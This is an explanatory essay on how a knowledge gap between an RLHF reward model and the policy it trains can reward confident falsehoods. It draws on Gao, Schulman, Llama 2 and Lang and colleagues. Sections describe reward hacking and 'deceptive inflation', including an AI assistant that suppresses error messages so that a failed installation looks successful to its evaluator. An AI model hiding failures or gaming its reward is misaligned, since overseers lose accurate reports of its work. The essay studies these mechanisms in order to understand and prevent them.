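# Knowledge mismatch between a reward model and the policy it trains

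## What do the reward model, the policy and the labeller each know?

Chatbot developers first train a language model to produce fluent text, then train it again to produce text that people approve of. Having people judge every response in the second round is impractical, so developers use a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical estimate of how good the response is. The policy is the language model that learns from these scores. The labellers are the people or AI systems whose judgements the reward model learned to predict. A knowledge mismatch exists when the policy and the reward model differ in which responses they can identify as true or false.

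Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Elsa Marten, a botanist invented for this example, who appears on only two or three web pages. The policy writes two drafts that are identical except for her birth year, which is 1887 in the first, correctly, and 1891 in the second. Whether training steers the policy towards the first draft depends on which of the policy, the reward model and the labeller know the year.

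### From language model to reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes three stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and it picks up most of its factual knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers that people wrote. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

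The later stages use far less data than pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training method later systems followed, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning and 33,000 for the reward model, and about 40 contractors did the labelling. Meta's Llama 2 models, by comparison, were pretrained on two trillion tokens. So if a model's weights contain Marten's birth year, the model almost certainly learned it in pretraining.

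A reward model is usually a language model with one part swapped. The network turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and a final layer (the "head") turns that list into probabilities for the next token. Developers remove this head and attach one that outputs a single number. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, changed nothing else in the architecture. They then trained the result on pairs of responses with the ranking loss

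loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ),

where x is the prompt, r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Lambert derives it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each item has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the item's score, this probability becomes σ(r_i − r_j). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. It is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the two tie, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, adding a constant to every score doesn't change it,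 so no particular score means "true".

In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the entries in the internal representation. The difference in score between the two Marten drafts is then a weighted sum of the differences between their representations. If nothing in the representation marks 1887 as a better fit for Marten than 1891, no choice of weights will favour the right year except by accident. Training adjusts the whole network along with the head, but the network cannot learn an obscure botanist's birth year from comparisons about recipes and cover letters.

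### How the score trains the policy

The policy's objective has two parts:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The first term is the average score of the responses y that the policy π generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities differ from those of π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty stabilised training and reduced reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores from the reward model but low scores from people.

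Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this objective. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value function, predicts the score. PPO makes the response's tokens more likely if the score was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower, and it limits the size of each step. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. Best-of-N is a cruder method that doesn't change the weights. The policy writes N responses, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Llama 2's developers also used a hybrid, which fine-tunes the policy on the best of several samples.

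The objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give in their survey: the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. For the two drafts this means

new odds of 1891 against 1887 = old odds × e^((r₁₈₉₁ − r₁₈₈₇)/β).

If the reward model scores the drafts equally, the odds do not change. If it scores the false draft higher by only β, the odds of the error grow by a factor of 2.7. Best-of-N similarly chooses between the drafts at random when their scores are tied.

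### Where each party's knowledge lies

Knowledge can be in a model's weights, in the text it reads, or in tools it can consult. The policy writes Marten's biography from its weights unless the prompt supplies relevant facts. If the user pastes in her obituary, both the policy and the reward model have the year, because both read the prompt. Labellers can also check the response against the obituary. On tasks where the prompt includes the source, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But if the policy runs a web search and the reward model sees only the finished biography, the search creates a mismatch, because the policy has read results that the reward model hasn't.

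A reward model's weights may hold fewer facts than the policy's. InstructGPT came in sizes up to 175 billion parameters, but all its reward models had 6 billion because larger ones needed more compute and were unstable to train. A model's size affects how many rare facts it holds. In Touvron and colleagues' tests of their pretrained models, the average score on two sets of factual questions rose from 48.9 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 63.6 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

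A scorer can use tools to check facts that aren't stored in its weights. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a scorer that compares the response with retrieved documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no error and 0 otherwise. Such a scorer doesn't need Marten's birth year stored in its weights, provided that the search finds a page that includes it. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly.

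Human labellers know what they remember, what the screen shows them and what they have time to look up. That is enough for famous facts, but not for Marten. In one public dataset, for example, a participant who had asked for the president of South Africa preferred the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to the one naming Jacob Zuma. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that labellers are often paid per example, which rewards haste, and that a confident tone can win approval for a wrong answer. More time doesn't solve the problem either. In an experiment the paper cites, people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit. An AI labeller relies on the knowledge in its own weights, with whatever gaps that has.

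The reward model learns what the labeller knows only through the labels, which record preferences that may have little to do with truth. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and to put truthfulness first only in the final evaluation. Their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Near-identical pairs are the hardest to learn from. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model matched the labeller's choice on 80.7% of the pairs where the labeller had called one response significantly better, but on 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", little better than chance. Two biographies that differ only in a year the labeller doesn't know would most likely fall in the second group.

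### Who knows the year

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as accessible to a model if some rewording of the question, or some change of instruction or sampling settings, brings out the right answer without adding hints. In this sense, a model can know a fact and still get it wrong when asked. This seems to be common. Among questions that a model first got wrong but answered correctly under some rewording, a Gemma model answered the typical question correctly on only 17% of thirty rewordings, and a Llama model on 13%.

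The rule is lenient for dates. Given ten rewordings, which is about the recommended number, a policy that guessed at random among twenty plausible birth years would get the right one at least once about 40% of the time. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the policy knows when Marten was born. A success rate well above chance is better evidence.

The rule also doesn't work for a reward model, because it outputs scores rather than answers. One could test what it knows by questioning the language model it was made from, or by checking whether it scores true drafts above false ones, but the two methods may give different results. Here, a reward model knows a fact if its network carries it in usable form or a tool supplies it, even if the score doesn't reflect it.

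| Policy | Reward model | Labeller | What happens to the 1891 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Does not know | Either | The policy could write 1887, but the score gives it no reason to |
| Does not know | Knows | Either | The score can mark the error down, and the policy can learn to write 1887 or omit the year |
| Does not know | Does not know | Either | The policy makes up a year, and the score cannot tell a lucky one from an unlucky one |
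| Knows | Knows | Does not know | The labels carry no information about the year, so the score may ignore what the reward model knows |

Knowledge mismatch means that one of the two models can tell 1891 is wrong and the other cannot. It causes trouble mainly when the policy is the one that can tell. A developer would want the reward model to be better informed, but it can teach the policy only by scoring the policy's samples, so if 1887 never appears in them, the scores cannot reinforce it. When neither model knows the date, there is no mismatch, but the policy still writes false biographies. It can also write them when both models know the date and the labeller does not.

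### Guesses and mistaken beliefs

A policy that does not know the year can be wrong in two ways, one of which is guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. The paper's analysis implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Common tests then reward guessing, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might be right.

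A mistaken belief looks different from outside: the policy writes 1891 every time, perhaps because one of the few pages about Marten has a misprint. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, turned the distinction into a test. They took a model's wrong answer, drew fifteen more at random and called the error self-consistent if all sixteen meant the same thing. Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, inconsistent errors fell steeply as the models grew, while self-consistent ones held steady or rose slightly. Bigger models guess wrong less often, it seems, but a larger share of the errors they still make are stable ones. (Stability is only a proxy for belief. A model with a strong default, such as 1 January for every unknown birthday, would pass the test while guessing.)

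Guesses are easier to detect. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to a question, group them by meaning and measure how much the meanings vary. In a test very similar to the Marten case, they applied this method to 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. It identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

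A reward model also needs different information to deal with the two kinds of error. It could discourage a guess without information about when Marten was born, so long as it detected that an exact year for someone so obscure was probably invented and gave a higher score to a draft that left the year out. To correct a mistaken belief, it needs evidence from its weights, the prompt or a tool that 1891 is wrong.

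### The argument in four steps

Touvron and colleagues started their reward models from chat model checkpoints, arguing briefly that a reward model should have the policy's knowledge. That argument consists of four claims.

1. **A reward model cannot penalise an error it cannot recognise.** This is close to a consequence of how the score works, with one exception: a reward model can penalise guessing in general without spotting the particular error.
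2. **Training exploits this.** Blindness alone is not enough, because equal scores leave the odds of the two drafts unchanged. Something else about false responses, such as a confident tone or welcome detail, has to earn them a higher score.
3. **A shared lineage supplies the missing knowledge.** If the reward model and the policy descend from the same checkpoint, whatever pretraining taught one about Marten it also taught the other, and fine-tuning has not erased it from either.
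4. **The reward model will use it.** The ranking loss rewards agreement with labellers. A network that carries the right year will act on it only if training on their choices leads it to score true statements higher, including statements the labellers could not check.

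## Where does the argument come from, and what did Llama 2 claim?

Touvron and colleagues published their three-sentence version of the argument in July 2023. Other researchers had already raised a similar worry about supervised fine-tuning, where the teacher supplies answers instead of scores.

### Imitating someone who knows more

The alignment researcher Leo Gao described the problem in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a post that was online by December 2021. Behaviour cloning means training a model to give the highest possible probability to whatever a human expert did in the same situation. Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers is one example. Gao argues that the expert may have information that the model lacks, and that the model learns to act as if it had it too.

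A footnote to the post gives the reason in one line of probability theory:

P(x) = Σ_h P(x|h) P(h).

Here x is what the expert writes, h is the information that only the expert has, and P(h) is the probability the model assigns to each possible value of h. The left side is the best prediction of the expert's words that the model can make without h. The right side describes drawing a value of h at random according to the model's beliefs, then writing what an expert who had observed that value would write. The two sides are equal, so a perfect imitator that lacks h behaves exactly like someone who guesses h and then treats the guess as an observation.

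Suppose the people who write example biographies always look up the birth year and state it without hedging. If a model assigns a 30% probability to 1887 as Elsa Marten's birth year, 20% to 1891 and 50% to other years combined, it will match the writers best by giving 1887 in 30% of its biographies, 1891 in 20% and some other year in the rest. It will be wrong 70% of the time and will never hedge, because the writers never did. If the writers instead found the year nine times out of ten and otherwise said they couldn't, the model would say it didn't know about one time in ten on questions of this kind, regardless of the probabilities it assigned.

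Such a model is well calibrated in one sense, because it writes each year with the probability it assigns to that year being correct. But a user who reads only one biography sees the year stated as fact, and would have to sample many biographies and compare the years to see the uncertainty.

The missing information can also be the answer to a calculation rather than a fact about the world. In Gao's other example, using a calculator carries a small penalty. A model that has read the same problem as the expert but is worse at mental arithmetic will still use the calculator only as often as the expert did. When the model knows more than the expert, it gathers information it doesn't need, then ignores it to match the expert's decisions. Gao considers this wasteful but usually less dangerous.

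One could in principle put everything the expert knows into the prompt. Gao thinks this is impractical because people rely on so much unstated information, and because if the developers leave something out, the model guesses and nobody notices. Reinforcement learning provides better incentives, since an overconfident model earns less reward than a calibrated one. But Gao warns that the model can game a hand-written or learned reward, and that the usual KL penalty applies equally to changes that improve calibration and changes that don't.

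Others shared Gao's worry. Commenters on the post pointed to *Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 paper by Ortega and colleagues on delusions in sequence models, and to the essay *Against Mimicry*.

### Schulman's lecture

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and was lead author on the PPO paper, applied the argument to chatbots in a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*. Local News Matters dates the lecture to 19 April 2023, and the technology news site The Decoder published a detailed account of it.

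Schulman pictured a language model as storing something like a graph of facts from pretraining, which fine-tuning teaches it to turn into answers. Suppose the fine-tuning data includes the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already has that fact, the example teaches it to answer from facts stored in its graph. But if the data also includes a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and that film is missing from the graph, the correct answer, "Solo", trains the model to produce a name it has no basis for.

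Later that month Goldberg (2023), a researcher in natural language processing, restated the argument in a note, writing that supervised training "teaches the model to lie". Goldberg explained that a model that doesn't know the answer can respond to such an example in two ways. It may memorise the pair, which does no harm but teaches it little, or it may generalise and learn to make something up whenever a question looks like this one. Developers fine-tune in the hope that models will generalise, so the better fine-tuning works, the more widely the model will make things up.

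Goldberg limits the claim to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. It doesn't cover summarising a supplied text or writing a story. Goldberg also says the argument "provably holds", which is too strong. The note contains no proof, and one has to measure how far a handful of unknown facts changes a model's behaviour on other questions.

The same problem arises when the teacher is another AI system. At the time, several groups were fine-tuning small public models on ChatGPT's answers, following the Alpaca recipe. According to The Decoder, Schulman predicted that a small model with fewer facts would learn to follow instructions this way, but also to hallucinate more. Goldberg adds that the small model may make the reverse error and learn to answer "I don't know" to questions it could have answered correctly, because ChatGPT couldn't answer them.

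### Why reinforcement learning was supposed to help

Schulman proposed first fine-tuning the model on examples of hedging, challenging a false premise and admitting a mistake, so that it could produce these responses. The examples would not teach the model when to use them, because the people writing them can't see which facts the model has learned. Reinforcement learning would teach that. The model answers in its own words, a scorer marks the answer, and over many questions the model learns that its uncertain answers tend to lose points. This requires the model to have some internal signal of its uncertainty, which Schulman thought language models had, at least for simple questions.

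Goldberg points out that the scorer can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it. Goldberg also worries that a model that learns to say it will do so too often, and suggests a high score for a correct answer, a medium-low score for abstaining and a strongly negative score for a wrong answer.

The sizes of these scores determine when a policy should hedge. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0.2 and a wrong answer scores −1. An answer with probability p of being right then scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering beats abstaining only if p is above 0.6. If a wrong answer scores 0 instead, answering is better whenever p is above 0.2. Both schemes rank the three outcomes in the same order, but a policy with a 50% chance of being right should abstain under the first and guess under the second.

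This explains Schulman's complaint, as The Decoder reports it, about the reward models OpenAI was using. They learned from rankings, so they predicted which of two answers a person would prefer but gave no useful signal of how much better or more correct it was. Under the ranking loss, the gap between two scores does estimate the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. The gap should be about 2.9 if 95% of labellers prefer a draft without a spelling mistake to one with it, and the same if 95% prefer a draft with a safe drug dose to one with a fatal dose. The gap reflects how far labellers agree, but the right threshold for hedging depends on how bad the error is.

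Long answers add to the difficulty because they are rarely wrong throughout. Schulman gave the example of a single error in a hundred lines of code. Labellers may also lack the information to check a statement, so RLHF ends up rewarding "what's convincing, what sounds right". Schulman suggested letting models look up and cite sources, and using other AI models to help with training, because labellers were struggling to keep up.

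So reinforcement learning removes the need for a teacher whose knowledge matches the model's, but it needs a scorer that can recognise a wrong answer. Goldberg assumes such a scorer in expecting made-up answers to get bad scores in the long run, and suggests one way to provide it: a second model can score the policy's answer on whether it agrees with a human-written reference answer. But that requires a reference answer for every question, which a general-purpose reward model doesn't have.

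### How OpenAI chose its reward models before 2023

OpenAI's earlier papers give other reasons for the size and starting point of their reward models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained policies of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They started each reward model from the same kind of fine-tuned summariser as the policy, added an output head with random weights, and kept the reward model, policy and value function the same size. They describe this set-up without arguing that the reward model has to know what the policy knows.

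Knowledge mismatch is hardly a problem for summaries, because the reward model reads the post as well as the summary and can check one against the other. Stiennon and colleagues found that it often did. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time, and a smaller one did so 92.9% of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. A reward model can evidently detect small factual differences when it is given the facts. These tests don't measure how it would score two different birth years for a botanist whom the prompt doesn't describe.

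Ouyang and colleagues moved to general questions in 2022 and let the sizes differ, at most pairing a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. They kept the reward model small for cost and stability. The two reasons were closely linked because they initialised PPO's value function from the reward model, so a larger reward model would have meant a larger value function too. They acknowledged that a 175-billion-parameter reward model might predict labellers' choices better, but in preliminary experiments the small one led to policies that were just as strong. They gave no figures for that comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the small reward model let more false statements through.

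They describe the reward model's starting point inconsistently, as the supervised fine-tuned model in the main text and as a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 in the appendix. They had fine-tuned that GPT-3 on public language datasets, including several question-answering datasets, and used it "mostly for historical reasons". They add that starting from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised model gave similar results. In any of these cases, the reward model did not come from the same pretrained model as the 175-billion-parameter policy, since models of different sizes are pretrained separately.

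The best starting point for a reward model wasn't obvious to others either. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports that, on one summarisation task, a reward model predicted human preferences less accurately when it started from the fine-tuned summariser. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) still describes the reward model as usually much smaller than the language model.

### What the Llama 2 passage claims

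Touvron and colleagues, unusually, gave a reason based on knowledge. They started their reward models from "pretrained chat model checkpoints" so that both models would benefit from what they had learned in pretraining. The reward model then "knows" what the chat model knows (the quotation marks are theirs). They write that this prevents an "information mismatch", which could lead to "favoring hallucinations".

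The Llama 2 passage cites no earlier work, so Gao's post and Schulman's lecture came first but may not have been its sources. They also describe a problem that arises when the teacher has more knowledge than the learner, whereas in Llama 2 the danger is a reward model with less knowledge than the policy. Gao's identity doesn't cover that case, because the policy isn't imitating the reward model. The claim needs a separate argument, which the passage doesn't give.

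The phrase "pretrained chat model checkpoints" is also ambiguous, because "pretrained" normally describes a model before fine-tuning and "chat model" describes one after it. The reward models might have started from the supervised fine-tuned model or from an earlier round of RLHF. This probably makes little difference to factual knowledge, since checkpoints of the same size all descend from the same pretraining run. Size is the larger uncertainty, because Touvron and colleagues do not specify which size of reward model finally scored each chat model. They trained reward models in several sizes and found that the larger ones were generally more accurate.

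The claims also vary in strength. A shared checkpoint does ensure that both models begin with the same knowledge. The claim that it "prevents" a mismatch is stronger, because a reward model trained on labellers' preferences may stop using a fact, or never use it in its score. Llama 2 hedges only the last claim, that a mismatch "could" lead to hallucination.

Touvron and colleagues had the same concern when they trained the chat model to stay in character over a long conversation. This training required a list of public figures for the model to imitate. They had Llama 2-Chat write the list so that the instructions would not name anyone absent from its pretraining data.

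### What Meta built

Meta's team trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict. They used the safety score when they had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out an unsafe response, or when the response scored below 0.15 for safety. Otherwise they used the helpfulness score, as they would for Marten's biography. They defined helpfulness as how well a response fulfils the user's request and provides the requested information. A labeller who doesn't check a biography could rate it helpful by this definition even if its birth year is invented.

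Touvron and colleagues collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, the first with about 5,600 and the last with about 249,000. Before each new round of tuning, labellers compared responses from the latest chat models. Touvron and colleagues explain that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's responses become unlike those it was trained on. Fresh comparisons address that problem, but they add facts about the world only where labellers know them. The comparisons also became less informative as the chat models improved, because labellers marked a growing share of pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure", the category in which the helpfulness reward model did little better than chance.

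One change to the loss partly meets Schulman's complaint about rankings. Labellers recorded how strongly they preferred a response, and Touvron and colleagues added a margin m to the ranking loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m ).

A clear preference gets a large margin m, which pushes the two scores further apart. In the version with the larger margins, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on the "significantly better" pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% on average. But the margin measures how strongly a labeller felt, and it was zero for "negligibly better" pairs, so it would not help separate the scores of two Marten biographies that differ only in the year.

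### The missing test

Touvron and colleagues tested this margin by training reward models with and without it, and did the same for an extra loss term that helps the safety reward model detect unsafe responses. They report no such experiment for the starting checkpoint in their RLHF section or fine-tuning appendix, so readers can't tell how much that choice helped, or whether it reduced hallucinations at all.

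The paper's comparisons with other reward models don't supply the missing evidence. On Meta's helpfulness test set, Meta's reward model matched the labeller's choice 63.2% of the time, against 53.8% for the Open Assistant reward model and 58.6% for GPT-4. But the other models differ from Meta's in size, architecture and training data as well as in lineage, and only Meta's had trained on Meta's labels. Accuracy on preference data is also a poor guide to how much knowledge a reward model has. GPT-4 scored 86.4 on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and the largest Llama 2 scored 68.9, so GPT-4 probably had more knowledge, yet it predicted the labellers' choices less accurately.

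In the human evaluation, raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT on factual questions. But Touvron and colleagues state that these results do not indicate how often either model hallucinates. They noticed cases where both answers were correct and the rater chose based on style.

Another part of the training created the kind of mismatch that Schulman had warned about three months earlier. When the team fine-tuned on the best of several samples, they drew the samples only from the 70-billion-parameter chat model, and fine-tuned the smaller chat models on the winning answers too. If the large model has Marten's birth year, 1887, in its weights and writes it, the 7-billion-parameter model learns to state a precise year for an obscure botanist, whether or not it has that year in its own weights. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because it would pick the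 answer with the correct date, and the small model would still be trained to state a fact that its weights may not contain.

The smaller models may have unlearned some of the habit later, when the team trained them with PPO, which scores a model's own answers, if the reward model gave their guesses low scores. Touvron and colleagues describe fine-tuning the smaller models on the large model's answers as distilling its capabilities into them, and leave the analysis of the effects to future work.

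## Why would a reward model that knows less reward confident falsehoods?

A reward model that cannot distinguish a correct year, say 1887, from an incorrect one, say 1891, has no basis for scoring one above the other. It can still encourage the hallucinations that Touvron and colleagues warn of if it scores a response with either year above one that leaves the year out.

### Paying for answers without checking them

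Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right is worth 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average, so answering beats abstaining only if p is above 0.6. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used these rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with PPO on quiz questions with known answers. The less familiar the question, the more often the model abstained. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed instead.

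*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) traces this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. The rule gives a policy a reason to abstain at the right moment, but it does not ensure that the policy knows its own p, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out.

If the scorer cannot check the answer, it has to give every confident answer the same reward, 5q − 3, where q is its estimate of the share of such answers that are true, which depends on its training data. With q = 0.8, each confident answer earns +1.0, so a policy with a 20% chance of being right gets +1.0 for an answer whose true value is −2.0. With q = 0.5, each confident answer earns −0.5, so even a policy that is right nine times out of ten does better to abstain, although its answers are worth +1.5. A scorer that cannot check answers therefore rewards confident falsehoods only when q is above 0.6, and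 when q is below 0.6 it discourages true answers too.

For Elsa Marten's biography, suppose the policy initially omits her birth year half the time, writes 1887 in 20% of drafts and gives a wrong year in 30%. Applying the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, with β = 1, gives:

| Scorer | Omits the year | Writes 1887 | Writes a wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50% | 20% | 30% |
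| Knows the year | 25% | 74% | 1% |
| Cannot check, q = 0.8 | 27% | 29% | 44% |
| Cannot check, q = 0.5 | 62% | 15% | 23% |

Neither of the scorers that cannot check the year changes the ratio of true to false years, so the correct year, 1887, still makes up 40% of the years the policy writes. The generous scorer gives a higher score to biographies that state a year, whether or not it is right. Because most of the stated years are wrong, the share of false biographies rises from 30% to 44%.

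Estimating q correctly does not solve the problem. Suppose the policy has a 90% chance of being right on four questions out of five and a 20% chance on the fifth, and the scorer cannot tell the two kinds of question apart. The correct q is 0.76, so every answer earns +0.8, which is what the answers are worth on average. That includes answers to the fifth question, so the policy keeps answering it. A policy that abstained on the fifth question would average 1.2 points per question, but no single value of q would lead to that policy.

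If the scorer can distinguish the two kinds of question, it can use a different q for each and get the right behaviour without knowing any of the answers. But it needs to know which questions are hard for this particular policy. If it treats every obscure birth year as a guess, it will teach even a policy that has learned Marten's birth year to leave it out.

Training on rankings makes a reward model more likely to favour answers it cannot check. Suppose labellers who know the facts always prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. A kind of answer that is right with probability q then wins a fraction q of its comparisons with "I don't know". The ranking loss pushes the difference between their scores towards log(q/(1 − q)), which is positive when q is above 0.5. At q = 0.55, the reward model scores the answer 0.2 above "I don't know", although the answer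 is worth −0.25 under the points system. Schulman complained that the comparisons did not record how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of evaluators who lack information. In their setting, the policy sees everything that happens, and a human evaluator sees only part of it. Let s be the full course of events, G(s) its true value (the "return") and O(s) what the evaluator observes. The evaluator's beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible course of events. The entry B(s|o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to s after observing o. To the evaluator, a course of events therefore looks as if it were worth

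G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

the average value of everything that could have produced the same observation, weighted by belief. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF recovers G_obs up to a constant. Training then maximises J_obs, the policy's average G_obs, when the developer wanted to maximise J, its average G.

In their main example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and then the software package CUDA, and the evaluator reads the log. The driver is worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation another 10, and a failed one −5. The assistant can also suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log, and the evaluator would deduct another point for this if it detected it. A log that mentions only the driver could therefore mean that the assistant never tried to install CUDA, which is worth 1 point in total, or that it failed and hid the error, which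 is worth −5.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who reads such a log considers the two explanations equally likely. The log then appears to be worth −2, while a visible failure is worth −4. An assistant that shows its errors averages 3.5 points, and the evaluator's estimate matches. One that hides them actually averages 3.0 but appears to average 4.5, so RLHF selects it. A more suspicious evaluator can remove this incentive. If the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, the log without an error message looks worse than the one with it.

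Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error E⁺ as the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimation error E⁻ as the reverse. Averaged over everything a policy does, these satisfy

E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J.

Their Theorem 4.5 follows almost directly. Suppose RLHF selects a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is worse. Then J_obs is higher and J is lower, so the right-hand side is larger. The left-hand side must also be larger, so overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both. They call the first outcome deceptive inflation, in which the policy appears to do better and the evaluator overrates it more. The second is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value so that the evaluator underrates it less.

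Overjustification appears in the same example if CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping after the driver is the best choice and earns 1 point, but to the evaluator it now appears to be worth −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors visible averages −2.5 in both true and apparent reward. RLHF therefore selects an assistant that attempts an installation even though it will probably fail, because the evaluator can see from the log that nothing was hidden.

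Both outcomes also occur in the quiz. When q = 0.8 and p = 0.2, the policy answers where it should abstain and the scorer overrates it, which is deceptive inflation. When q = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the policy abstains, which loses 1.5 points but stops the scorer from underrating it. This meets the definition of overjustification, although the term fits poorly because the policy says "I don't know" rather than justifying an answer.

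The theorem classifies the damage but does not predict its size. "Deceptive" here does not imply an intention to deceive. Overestimation can be harmless, as in another of their examples, where the evaluator overrates the best available action and training selects it anyway.

If developers know what the evaluator believes, they can sometimes infer the true return from the feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, and the corrected method found the best policy in three where standard RLHF had failed. The correction did not help with the hidden error message described above. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so developers cannot use the feedback to infer a separate value for each case. Similarly, knowing that labellers believe 80% of the birth years they read does not tell developers which years are false.

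### When the gap is in the weights

The theorem assumes that a given course of events always produces the same observation, that the evaluator's beliefs do not change with the policy, and that the evaluator computes each option's expected value and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Lang and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic, but they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

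A reward model, unlike someone reading an incomplete log, has the whole biography but lacks a fact about the world. The theory still applies if s includes Marten's true birth year and the observation O(s) is only the text. A draft that says 1891 then produces the same observation whether 1891 is right or wrong.

A reward model less obviously has anything like the beliefs in B, but training gives it a rough equivalent. A network that learns to predict informed labellers' scores does best by predicting the average score for responses it cannot tell apart, which is what G_obs describes. An actual reward model may not do this consistently. It may score 1891 slightly above 1887 because of some accident in its training data, and the policy will then learn to favour the wrong year.

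The remedy also differs. Giving an evaluator the full log lets them see the failed installation, but rereading Marten's biography does not help a reward model determine when she was born.

A person who has been fooled may also grow suspicious, but a reward model's weights stay fixed until developers retrain it. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs would equal J for an evaluator who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly. In the quiz, such an evaluator would use a higher q for a policy that abstained on its weak questions, so it could pick the better of two finished policies. PPO instead compares individual responses under a fixed scorer, so a policy gets no credit for improving the average by declining to answer.

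Finally, Lang and colleagues assume that the policy sees the truth. A policy that does not know Marten's birth year cannot hide it, but the proof still holds because it compares any two policies. The best available policy may then be one that omits the year.

### Errors the policy could have caught

So far the policy has had only an overall chance of being right, but it may also have some internal sign that a particular answer is wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o could decline multiple-choice questions. Its confidence in its answer drove its decision whether to decline, even after the analysis controlled for the question's difficulty.

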